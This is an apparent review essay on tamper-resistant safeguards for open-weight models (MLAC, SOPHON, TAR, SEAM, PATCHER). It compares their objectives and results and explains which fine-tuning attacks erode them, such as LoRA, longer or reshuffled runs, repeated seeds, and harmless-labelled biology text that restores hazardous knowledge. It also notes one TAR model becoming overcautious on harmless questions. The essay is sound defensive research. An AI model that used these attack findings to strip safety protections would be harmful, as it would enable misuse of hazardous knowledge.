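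*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run that test. It reviews fifteen defences, places MLAC among those that train against a short simulated attack, and argues that nothing maintains such protection once an attacker trains for more steps than were simulated. Its experiments with longer fine-tuning covered six other defences, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result for MLAC. It also cites a standard check from research on adversarial attacks, which is to plot the attacker's success against the number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps does not increase it. The plots for BERT-tiny show accuracy against the number of examples instead.

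### Attackers with more data or other methods

The experiment assumes that labelled examples are scarce, but they are easy to produce for this task. De-Arteaga and colleagues had labelled nearly 400,000 biographies automatically from their pronouns. An attacker could do the same, replace the pronouns with "they", and have a training set thousands of times larger than the largest one in the experiment. The assumption is more plausible for religion or sexual orientation, which biographies rarely indicate so clearly.

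With that much data, an attacker would benefit from the released model mainly by needing less computation. "Self-Destructing Models" does not measure this saving, so the experiment cannot show whether MLAC increases the computation needed by an attacker who has plenty of data.

The attacker and the defender also used the same dataset. They trained on different biographies, but all of them had the same format and the same pronoun changes. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls resistance to new examples of this kind in-domain generalisation, and resistance to attacks that use a different kind of data cross-domain generalisation. Someone who wanted to identify the gender of people writing job applications or social media posts would be fine-tuning on a kind of text that MLAC training had not included. The block might carry over if MLAC had changed how the network learns about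 gender in general, but it might not if MLAC had only affected clues typical of biographies.

The defender also had far more data than the attacker. If Mitchell and colleagues kept the original split, MLAC trained on 258,370 biographies, about 1,300 times as many as in the attacker's largest set. Developers may have far less data for rarer harms, and the experiment did not vary how much data the defender had.

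The attacks all used ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker could instead train only adapters, which are small new layers placed between the existing ones. Prefix tuning also leaves the network's weights unchanged, and trains a short series of vectors that the network processes together with the text. MLAC's inner loop did not simulate either method, and it is hard to predict whether they would get around the block. They train fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but they also do not change the weights that MLAC had arranged to respond badly to training.

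The search also didn't try resetting layers to random values. BERT-tiny has only two transformer layers, so resetting one would discard half of them. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown much about an attacker who resets a small part of a deep network and keeps the rest.

An attacker could also guess people's gender without fine-tuning the blocked model or using any labelled biographies. They could run the model as its developer intended, collect its predictions of people's professions, and look up the more common gender for each profession in public statistics. In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, 14.6% of surgeons are women, so guessing that every surgeon is a man would be right about 85% of the time. Almost all the other occupations are also unbalanced, though often less so.

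### How useful did the model remain?

The result for professions is weaker evidence than the comparison with BERT-tiny suggests. MLAC's outer loop trained the model directly on professions for 50,000 rounds, while the ordinary BERT-tiny learned the task from a few examples, so the MLAC model should do better. Mitchell and colleagues say they expected this result and only wanted to find out whether a model could keep its performance on the desired task while they blocked the harmful one. They used separate held-out biographies for the final tuning and for the evaluation, so the model was not just repeating memorised answers.

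A better way to measure how much the block harms performance on professions is to compare the blocked model with a BERT-tiny trained on professions for just as long without the block. Mitchell and colleagues state that nearly all their models retained performance on professions, which suggests that the block did little harm.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a network trained from random weights on professions alone. Without pretraining, such a network would give an attacker less to exploit. With hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, it might still identify professions quite well. De-Arteaga and colleagues had trained a simple classifier that uses no pretraining and considers only which words a biography contains. Choosing among 28 occupations, it recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. If a small network trained from scratch could match the blocked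 model on professions, a developer who needed only that task would have little reason to use MLAC.

The case for MLAC is therefore strongest when a developer wants to keep the general benefits of pretraining. But the experiment did not test whether the blocked BERT-tiny could still learn a new harmless task, such as detecting spam, more easily than a randomly initialized one.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this ability trainability and cites the Stanford paper as having demonstrated it. But in the workshop version, Mitchell and colleagues explicitly leave preserving fine-tunability to future work. Their experiment instead provides evidence of what the immunization paper calls stability, which means that the released model still performs well on harmless tasks without more training. That evidence covers only one task. The immunization paper recommends testing stability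 on several standard tests of general ability, and trainability on tasks the model does badly at first, so that any learning is visible.

Testing how quickly the blocked model learns unrelated tasks would also help explain how the block works. If it learned them as quickly as ordinary BERT-tiny, MLAC would have interfered specifically with learning gender identification. If it learned everything except professions slowly, MLAC would have damaged the pretrained network more broadly. The published results are consistent with both outcomes.

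### Future work and reuse

Mitchell and colleagues identified many of these gaps themselves. Besides measuring fine-tunability, they proposed trying the method on larger models, testing whether a block carries over to related datasets, and training and evaluating it against stronger attackers, including ones that use adapters and prefix tuning.

The group published its code, with commands for training a model with 16 inner steps and for attacking it with the same four dataset sizes and six seeds. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the BERT-tiny experiment, although the model is so small that a rerun would take little compute, so the evidence for the original result still comes from the group that proposed the method.

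*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) comes closest to a replication. It adapts MLAC to Llama-3-8B, a much larger, text-generating model with 8 billion parameters, for comparison with its own defence. The adapted version is called MLAC-AR, for autoregressive, because the model predicts one token at a time. The harmful task was to answer multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

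Training diverged under various settings until Tamirisa and colleagues capped the harmful loss at the value for a model that gives every token the same probability. Calibration had similarly capped the loss at 0.69 in the original two-label task. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 11.76.

MLAC-AR resisted fine-tuning attacks better on the chemistry questions than on the biology questions. On biology, the undefended model scored 70.5%, and guessing would score 25%. MLAC-AR lowered the score to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it to 50.6% on average. On chemistry, the undefended model scored 47.8%. MLAC-AR lowered the score to 29.9%, and the attacks raised it only to 33.6%.

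The defence also made the model much worse at other subjects. The version that blocked computer security scored 36.0% on a test of general knowledge, down from 68.2%. A test on professions alone could not have detected this loss. Tamirisa and colleagues changed the model, the task and parts of the algorithm, so we can't tell from these figures whether the original experiment would replicate.

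## Changing the objective for image models and large language models

MLAC raises the attacker's cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. In the BERT-tiny experiment, calibration kept the harmful loss from rising above 0.69. Teams that applied the same idea to image models and large language models had no such cap, so they had to change what the outer loop optimises.

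### Why maximising cross-entropy is unstable

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) sought a way to publish a pretrained image classifier that would be no easier to fine-tune for a restricted task than a network with random weights. Their method has the same inner and outer loops as MLAC, though they credit the idea of simulating fine-tuning to MAML and do not cite the Stanford group.

A classifier gives each label i a score zᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

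pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If c is the correct label, the cross-entropy is

−log p_c = −z_c + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is p_c − 1 with respect to the correct label's score and pᵢ with respect to every other score. The gradient is therefore the probabilities the classifier gives minus the ones it should give.

This suits ordinary training because, as the classifier improves, p_c approaches 1, the gradient shrinks and training settles. When the outer loop raises the loss instead, the gradient grows as the classifier gets worse. Its size for the correct label approaches 1, so the scores keep moving apart however bad the classifier already is. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss jumped abruptly or became "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result.

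They proposed two replacements, both of which the outer loop minimises. Inverse cross-entropy is

−log(1 − p_c)

which falls to zero as the probability of the correct label does. Its derivative for the correct label's score is p_c, so the gradient fades as the classifier gets worse. The other loss measures how far the probabilities are from uniform:

−(1/C) Σ log(C·pⱼ)

where C is the number of labels. Its derivative for each score is pᵢ − 1/C, which is zero when every label has the same probability.

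With ten labels, the size of the gradient on the correct label's score is:

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the uniform loss pushes the probability back up towards 0.1. Deng and colleagues used the two losses in more than 200 training runs and saw no instability.

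The choice between the two losses affects what the defence blocks. Inverse cross-entropy requires labels for a specific task and targets that task, so a developer could use it on photographs of faces to block racial profiling and still allow the model to identify gender. The uniform loss needs only the photographs, and Deng and colleagues expect it to suppress every classification task that uses them. The uniform loss would probably have been a poor choice for the Stanford experiment, where the desired and harmful tasks used the same biographies.

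Inverse cross-entropy rewards a classifier for being confidently wrong, a weakness that MLAC's calibration was meant to prevent. In some of the SOPHON tests, accuracy on a ten-class task stayed near 1%, while random guessing would score 10%. A model that is wrong this reliably still has information about the right answer, which a cleverer attacker might be able to use.

Image generators learn to predict and remove the noise in a picture. Deng and colleagues trained one to predict no noise after a simulated attack. They then fine-tuned the protected generator on celebrity faces for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, but its mean squared error was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a network trained from scratch.

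### Blocking an image classification task

SOPHON alternates between an update that blocks the harmful task and an update that preserves the desired one, whereas MLAC combines the two losses in a single update. Each blocking update simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning with Adam. SOPHON draws the simulated attacker's learning rate at random from values between 0.000001 and 0.01, varies the batch size, and sometimes resets the last layer. MLAC's simulated attacker instead learns its own head and learning rate. SOPHON uses first-order gradients to save computation.

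The main test used CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million parameters. Deng and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and blocked it from learning CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Sinitsin and colleagues had used for model editing. Half of the CIFAR-10 training images went to the defender and half to the attacker. The table gives accuracy after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, or 5,000 steps:

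| Model | ImageNette, before the attack | CIFAR-10, all layers tuned | CIFAR-10, new head and all layers tuned | CIFAR-10, only a new head tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

A network trained from scratch on the same images reached 62.7%. Non-transferable learning, which trains a classifier to fail on one source of images but doesn't simulate fine-tuning during training, gave no protection once the attacker tuned every layer. This agrees with the Stanford group's result for adversarial censoring, which used text and a model one-twelfth the size.

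By the Stanford definition, ordinary pretraining gave this attacker an advantage of about 22 percentage points, and SOPHON removed all of it. The further drop to 15% adds no protection, because anyone can start from random weights and reach 62.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the fine-tuned SOPHON model reached only 11.8%, but a network trained from scratch reached 98.4%. The unprotected model reached 99.0%, so the defence lowered the attacker's best result by 0.6 points.

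The attacks in the table used momentum, a simpler optimiser than the Adam that SOPHON had simulated. After 20 epochs, the attacker reached 50.2% accuracy with Adam and 56.4% with Adadelta, a related optimiser. Accuracy was still rising, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30 epochs, and it levelled off at 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. They report that this was 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch, but took about ten times the effort. They describe the protected model as caught in a local optimum that is hard to escape. These runs look more like the starting point near the ridge in the two-valley example, where fine-tuning is slow at first and then succeeds.

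Protection lowered accuracy on the desired task. Deng and colleagues tested five architectures with 9.6 to 54 million parameters, and the largest protected model was the most accurate. They suggest that bigger models may meet both goals more easily. However, the unprotected models also became more accurate with size, and protection lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 points in all five architectures.

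### TAR and the move to Llama

Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in August 2024 and revised their paper in February 2025. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as BERT-tiny. They mainly aimed to stop the model from answering multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which they also used to test their version of MLAC.

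TAR starts with a safeguard that need not survive tampering. For this, the TAR paper uses a method called random mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model's internal activations on hazardous text to point towards those vectors. The activations on that text then carry little usable information. Like censoring, random mapping changes what the model can do on release but does not address what it can relearn.

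The second phase repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Choose a simulated attack from a small set and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the attack, measure a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attack has not used, and save its gradient.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and compute the gradient of a second loss, which preserves general ability.
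4. Update the weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients. For biology, the tamper-resistance gradient had four times the weight of the other.

The loss in step 3 combines ordinary next-token prediction with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on harmless text.

First-order gradients make this practical because they treat the changes an attack makes to the weights as constant. The program can then compute each gradient, add it to a running total and discard the intermediate results, which MLAC has to keep. Even with lower memory use, TAR ran on eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

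### Why TAR uses entropy

TAR's tamper-resistance loss is the negative entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability, reaching 11.76 for Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The simulated attacker still lowers cross-entropy, as a real one would, but the outer loop now raises entropy instead of the attacker's own loss. Like SOPHON's uniform loss, entropy has a natural limit and does not depend on which token is correct.

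Tamirisa and colleagues compared this objective with negated cross-entropy, capped to prevent divergence, by tracking the attacker's loss within each simulated attack. With negated cross-entropy, the outer loop learned to raise the loss sharply in the first few steps, but it then fell quickly and stayed low. With entropy, the loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps. The researchers describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value.

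One possible reason is that averaging the loss over an attack can reward an early spike, as in MLAC. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TAR also averages the entropy over the attack. The paper supports its choice of loss with experiments and an intuition, but does not derive why entropy works better.

A uniform prediction still gives the attacker a strong gradient. With cross-entropy loss and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the gradient on the correct token's score is 1/128,256 − 1, close to its largest possible magnitude, so the attacker has a clear signal about which score to raise. If the attack makes no progress, the cause must be how the scores respond to changes in the weights. The new losses in SOPHON and TAR therefore help the defender's own training settle, but they do not automatically make the attacker's training harder.

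### How well TAR resisted attack

For the biology questions, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks, each with three random seeds. The attacks lasted 500 steps, far longer than the simulated ones, and varied in their optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and data. The paper also tests each phase of TAR without the other:

| Model | General knowledge, before attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, average after attack |
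|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial phase only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Guessing would score 25%. The initial safeguard mainly lowers the model's score at release. On its own, it works very well until someone fine-tunes the model, because nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning comes from the adversarial phase.

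The full method lowered the general knowledge score by 12.6 points, and the average loss across biology, chemistry and computer security was 10.6 points. A developer can regain some ability by accepting less resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues lowered the weight of the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1, the general knowledge score recovered to 62.5%, but the biology score after attack also rose, to 39.9%.

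Resistance also depended on which attacks the developer simulated. One attack, which fine-tunes on harmless and hazardous text in turn, broke earlier versions of TAR. When the simulated set left out this kind of attack, the attack raised the biology score to 58.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks was 44.9%. Adding it to the set lowered these figures to 29.7% and 35.2%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness, but has to find it before publishing the weights. The simulated attacks all updated the full set of weights, and the final version's resistance was still uneven against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

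The Stanford group did not test whether its blocked model could still learn new harmless tasks. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the biology safeguard on economics texts. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They also report that where TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the attack had also lowered the model's general knowledge. They consider this the attacker's problem, but warn that an honest user whose data happened to contain hazardous text could damage the model in the same way.

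The same procedure gave weaker results when the aim was to preserve refusals. The outer loop used a preference loss, which trained the model to favour refusals over harmful answers even after a simulated attack. After real attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama. Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe than ordinary Llama, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

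### MLAC and SOPHON on the same language model

An appendix to the TAR paper compares all three methods on Llama. MLAC-AR, the version of MLAC for text generation, keeps the negated cross-entropy but caps it at 11.76. SOPHON-AR keeps SOPHON's alternating updates and its inverse cross-entropy. In the table, "hazardous" means accuracy on the questions the defence should block.

| Blocked subject | Defence | General knowledge | Hazardous, before attack | Hazardous, after attack |
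|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | MLAC-AR | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | MLAC-AR | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

SOPHON-AR appears to resist attacks well, but it scores close to random guessing on general knowledge. Training had ruined the model, so its low scores on hazardous knowledge are not evidence of selective blocking. Inverse cross-entropy had been stable on image models, but Tamirisa and colleagues could not produce a usable language model with it despite extensive tuning.

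MLAC-AR preserved more general knowledge than SOPHON-AR, but TAR preserved more than either and resisted attacks better in all three subjects. TAR's developers also adapted the two competing methods, so the comparison may understate what MLAC or SOPHON could achieve with further work. The results still suggest that capping the attacker's loss prevents divergence but does not make the original objective a good one for language models.

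### A model that collapses when someone misuses it

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) changed the goal in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. The Stanford group's self-destructing model keeps an attacker from benefiting from pretraining on one harmful task. The newer method, SEAM, fits the name "self-destructing" much better, because harmful fine-tuning is meant to wreck the model's general abilities, so that an attacker who makes it comply with harmful requests gets a model too incoherent to be useful.

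SEAM does not simulate an attack. It works on two gradients at the current weights: g_h, from harmful questions with harmful answers, and g_b, from ordinary instructions with helpful answers. One small step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the loss on ordinary tasks by approximately

−η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the harmful step also improves ordinary performance. If they point in opposite directions, the same step makes ordinary performance worse. For example, with η = 0.1 and a dot product of −2, the ordinary loss rises by about 0.2.

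The training objective is

L_unlearn + α·L_refuse + β·cos(g_h, g_b)

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed, so minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions, which sets the trap. L_unlearn raises the loss on harmful answers, with a logarithm to limit the damage. The attacker then needs more steps, which do more harm to the model. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the rest of the training stable.

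Minimising the cosine requires second derivatives, because it contains gradients. SEAM estimates them by moving the weights a very short distance ε in a chosen direction v and measuring how the gradient g changes:

Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

where H is the Hessian. This avoids backpropagating through a gradient. Even so, the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

Before any attack, the defence lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four tests of general ability only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. Wang and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples. At low learning rates the model stayed safe, and at the highest rate its general score fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. A version trained without the cosine term kept its general ability after the attacks, which is good evidence that the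 opposed gradients cause the collapse.

An attacker might try to preserve the model's general abilities by mixing harmful examples into ordinary ones. With 20% harmful data, the model kept those abilities, but its harmfulness score reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

SEAM protected less completely against kinds of harm that it had not trained on. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. When they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the others, the gentlest attack gave a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, so it narrowly succeeded by their standard. The undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness under the same conditions.

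They also write that the 2023 self-destructing models remain vulnerable to high learning rates and large harmful datasets. However, they did not test MLAC, reasoning that TAR is an improved version of it for language models. SEAM's own protection depends on two gradients pointing in opposing directions at the released weights. The objective does not keep them opposed once an attacker has moved the weights far away, so the method depends on the model breaking down before then.

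### Simulated attacks in 2026

In 2026, researchers were still developing defences that train against a simulated attack. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen methods and put six in this group, including MLAC and TAR. Most of the newer ones simulate less than MLAC did. CTRAP simulates a single harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token, which combines a simulated attack with SEAM's goal of collapse. Antibody trains the model to give a generic refusal after a simulated harmful update. AntiDote replaces the simulated training run with harmful LoRA updates that a second network generates. Zloczower and colleagues found that longer training eroded the protection of all six defences they tested, including CTRAP.

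*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) measures the same two goals without clearly simulating an attacker. It adds a stage called update-matched unlearning after an existing unlearning method. On Llama-3.2-3B, this stage reduced how much removed knowledge came back under attacks that changed all the weights. In separate tests, it also made models better at learning to sort news articles by topic.

The method that most directly extends the Stanford approach is PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates longer attacks and makes them cheaper by using each one many times. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and saves the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

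½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The model learns to give safe answers both as it stands and with the attack's changes added to its weights. The program repeats this cycle 15 times, simulating 4,500 attack steps in total. A fresh 300-step attack for every defensive step would have required 4.5 million.

PATCHER never maximises a loss, so it avoids the problem that SOPHON and TAR had to solve. Both terms of its objective are ordinary cross-entropies that training minimises. The attacker's loss on harmful answers rose even though the objective does not include it.

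The accompanying analysis explains why longer simulations should help by bounding the error in the defender's gradient for small learning rates. One part of the bound grows with the gap in step count between the real and simulated attacks, so a longer simulation shrinks it. Another part grows with the length of the real attack and remains even when both attacks have the same number of steps, because PATCHER, like TAR, ignores how the attack depends on the starting weights. Reusing δ adds only a smaller, second-order error. In the experiments, PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and much more with 300, but further increases brought diminishing gains.

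The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and attacks of 2,000 steps that updated all the weights. The training data mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. On one standard benchmark, the attacked model answered 18.2% of harmful requests after PATCHER training, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long to train as ordinary safety training, slightly less than TAR.

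Those attacks used new examples from the same dataset that PATCHER had trained against. With harmful examples from a second dataset, the figure fell from 70.4% to 37.1%, and with a third it fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* suggests that larger datasets produce more varied attack paths, which a small number of saved attacks cannot represent.

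## Whether the small result carries over to large language models

The BERT-tiny result carries over to large language models only if five assumptions hold. Mitchell and colleagues did not claim that these assumptions hold. They called their work "only a first step" and the experiment a "constrained setting". But policymakers, including the US standards agency NIST, have since begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open models, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

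| Assumption | In the BERT-tiny experiment | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a broad ability is like blocking a label | Two labels, male and female | Any text that would help someone do harm |
| One desired task can stand in for general ability | Identifying professions | Many uses, most of them unknown to the developer |
| A short simulated attack protects against a long one | 16 steps against up to 1,000 | 64 steps in TAR, against as many as the attacker can afford |
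| A tuned search over ordinary fine-tuning represents real attackers | 50 runs per search | Any change to the weights, the prompts or the internal activations |
| Random weights are the right comparison | Starting again is cheap | Starting again costs millions of dollars |

### Blocking a broad ability

Researchers can use accuracy to measure how well a model identifies gender, but they have no single score for whether a language model can help with a biological weapon, so they have to test something narrower. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that a model unable to answer their multiple-choice questions also lacks the more dangerous knowledge.

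The developer also has to represent the ability with examples. For biology, TAR trained against about 62,000 passages of text. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested it against attacks that used a separate collection of about 600,000 passages, which is a reasonable check that the block covers more than its own training data. They could not find a comparable collection for chemistry or computer security, so TAR's best result, on chemistry, comes from an easier set of attacks.

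Even a low score on the questions can be misleading. The first published TAR model scored at chance on the biology questions in the standard format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format, read the full answers, and found that the model got more than 45% right without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their training data. The ordinary conversations meant to preserve general ability also contained a lot of the hazardous text, so one part of the training preserved what the other was meant to remove. They trained a second version on cleaned data, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat format no longer raised its score.

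MLAC's calibration step checks for swapped labels, which are the only way a two-label classifier can hide a right answer. A language model can hide knowledge in far more ways, and no test can cover every possible prompt.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the second TAR model on biology text labelled harmless, and the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. They argue that text without the hazardous knowledge cannot teach it, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. However, a language model had assigned the labels and may have mislabelled some passages. The result for RepNoise, a defence that turns a model's internal activations on harmful text into noise, does not have this weakness. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless questions and answers was enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

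TAR supports the assumption for one narrow proxy and a limited set of attacks. Nobody has tested it for the abilities that developers fear. PATCHER still let through 71.4% of harmful requests when the attacker used one unfamiliar dataset, which suggests that a block may be tied more closely to its training examples than to the underlying ability.

### Keeping the rest of the model's abilities

Later work has refuted the idea that a model that still performs well on one task has kept its general ability. The clearest evidence is the adaptation of MLAC to Llama, which nearly halved the model's general knowledge score when it blocked computer security.

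TAR's developers reported a loss of 10.6 percentage points in general knowledge, but the loss looks larger on a harder test. In *TamperBench*, a published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a more difficult set of questions on many subjects, compared with 45% for ordinary Llama. About eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered Llama models' scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%.

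Qi and colleagues found that the second TAR model had become too cautious about harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused, because the training had focused on knowledge and had not protected refusals.

A single test can be a good stand-in for others if it is broad enough. In *TamperBench*, when an attacked model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Profession identification draws on a much narrower range of a model's abilities.

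These results don't prove that a block must damage the model. SEAM lowered Llama-2's average general score by less than one point. Better settings can also limit the damage. *TamperBench* tuned two defences on three models and reduced the damage in five of the six cases. One of the defences was Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful step lowers its loss on harmful answers as little as possible. When Booster was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning reduced the drop in its MMLU-Pro score from 14 points to 8.

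### Short simulations and long attacks

To test the effect of simulation length, Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then attacked each one for 1,000 steps with hazardous biology text held out from training. In every case the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before dropping, and longer simulations made the plateau higher and longer. The Stanford group had found the same pattern with 0, 4 and 16 steps, so the benefit of longer simulations carries over to a model about 1,800 times larger.

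In one attack on the 64-step version, the loss stopped falling after the first 200 of 1,000 steps and never went below 7. The same attack undid an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than 20 steps. But when Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with the data in different orders, the plateau was consistent only for the first 500 steps. The original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to Qi and colleagues, but the revised paper claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

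A 500-step attack on TAR is about eight times as long as the simulation. The BERT-tiny experiment had a larger margin, 60-fold, but its attackers had very little data. With 64 passages in each batch, the attack on TAR processes 32,000 passages, which makes it a much better test of whether a block lasts.

The theory does not yet explain why longer simulations help so much. For small learning rates, the bound on the defender's gradient error in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* is approximately

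η (M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train))

where T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, η is the learning rate, and the other letters are constants that describe the losses. For a 1,000-step attack, going from 8 simulated steps to 64 reduces the gap from 992 to 936. The bound therefore shrinks by less than 6%, while TAR's plateau changed substantially. The bound describes a simplified defence and only limits the error from above, so the two results do not conflict, but a developer could not use it to predict how long a block will last.

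Zloczower and colleagues found that longer training eroded six defences. They tested each defence on four models at three learning rates, training for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. In all 72 runs the model scored higher after training than at release, by 0.37 on average. Any increase, however small, counts towards the 72. The Llama-3.1 result is stronger evidence that training eroded the defences, because at the highest learning rate all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

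The exceptions were a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks that succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. The six defences did not include MLAC or TAR, and Booster and CTRAP simulated only a single step. The study is therefore strong evidence about defences in general, but weaker evidence about deep inner loops.

Long attacks are also cheap. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained on filtered data, cost about $200. At that price, the 500 steps that TAR reliably withstands would cost about $10. The estimate is for fairly small models, and larger ones cost more per step.

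Short simulations protect against attacks several times as long, but there is no evidence that they protect against an attacker who keeps going. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues that describes a similar gap across the field. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred steps.

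### Ordinary fine-tuning and real attackers

The Stanford experiment was stricter in one respect than some later work on much larger models. Its attacker kept the best of 50 runs, while Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average over a fixed list of attacks.

An average over many attacks can hide the few that succeed, which matter most because an attacker would choose one of them. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% on the hazardous questions and two others raise it to 65%, the average is only 32.5%. Qi and colleagues made this criticism of the first TAR paper. Of its 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and those two largely broke the defence.

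Qi and colleagues, including Peter Henderson, who had co-led the Stanford work, then repeated some of the attacks. They tested the TAR model that its developers had published, using four sets of attack settings from the paper and two of their own. They ran each set for 1,000 steps with five random seeds.

They reran three of the original attacks with five seeds each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, all three exceeded 60% at least once, not far below the 70% or so that Llama had scored before the defence. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the original experiments were incomplete rather than wrong. An attacker with a copy of the weights can make as many attempts as they can pay for, and even if an attack works only 30% of the time, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one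 success.

RepNoise had the same problem. Its original tests always presented the attacker's data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, then at two of the three learning rates, the best of five attacks made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

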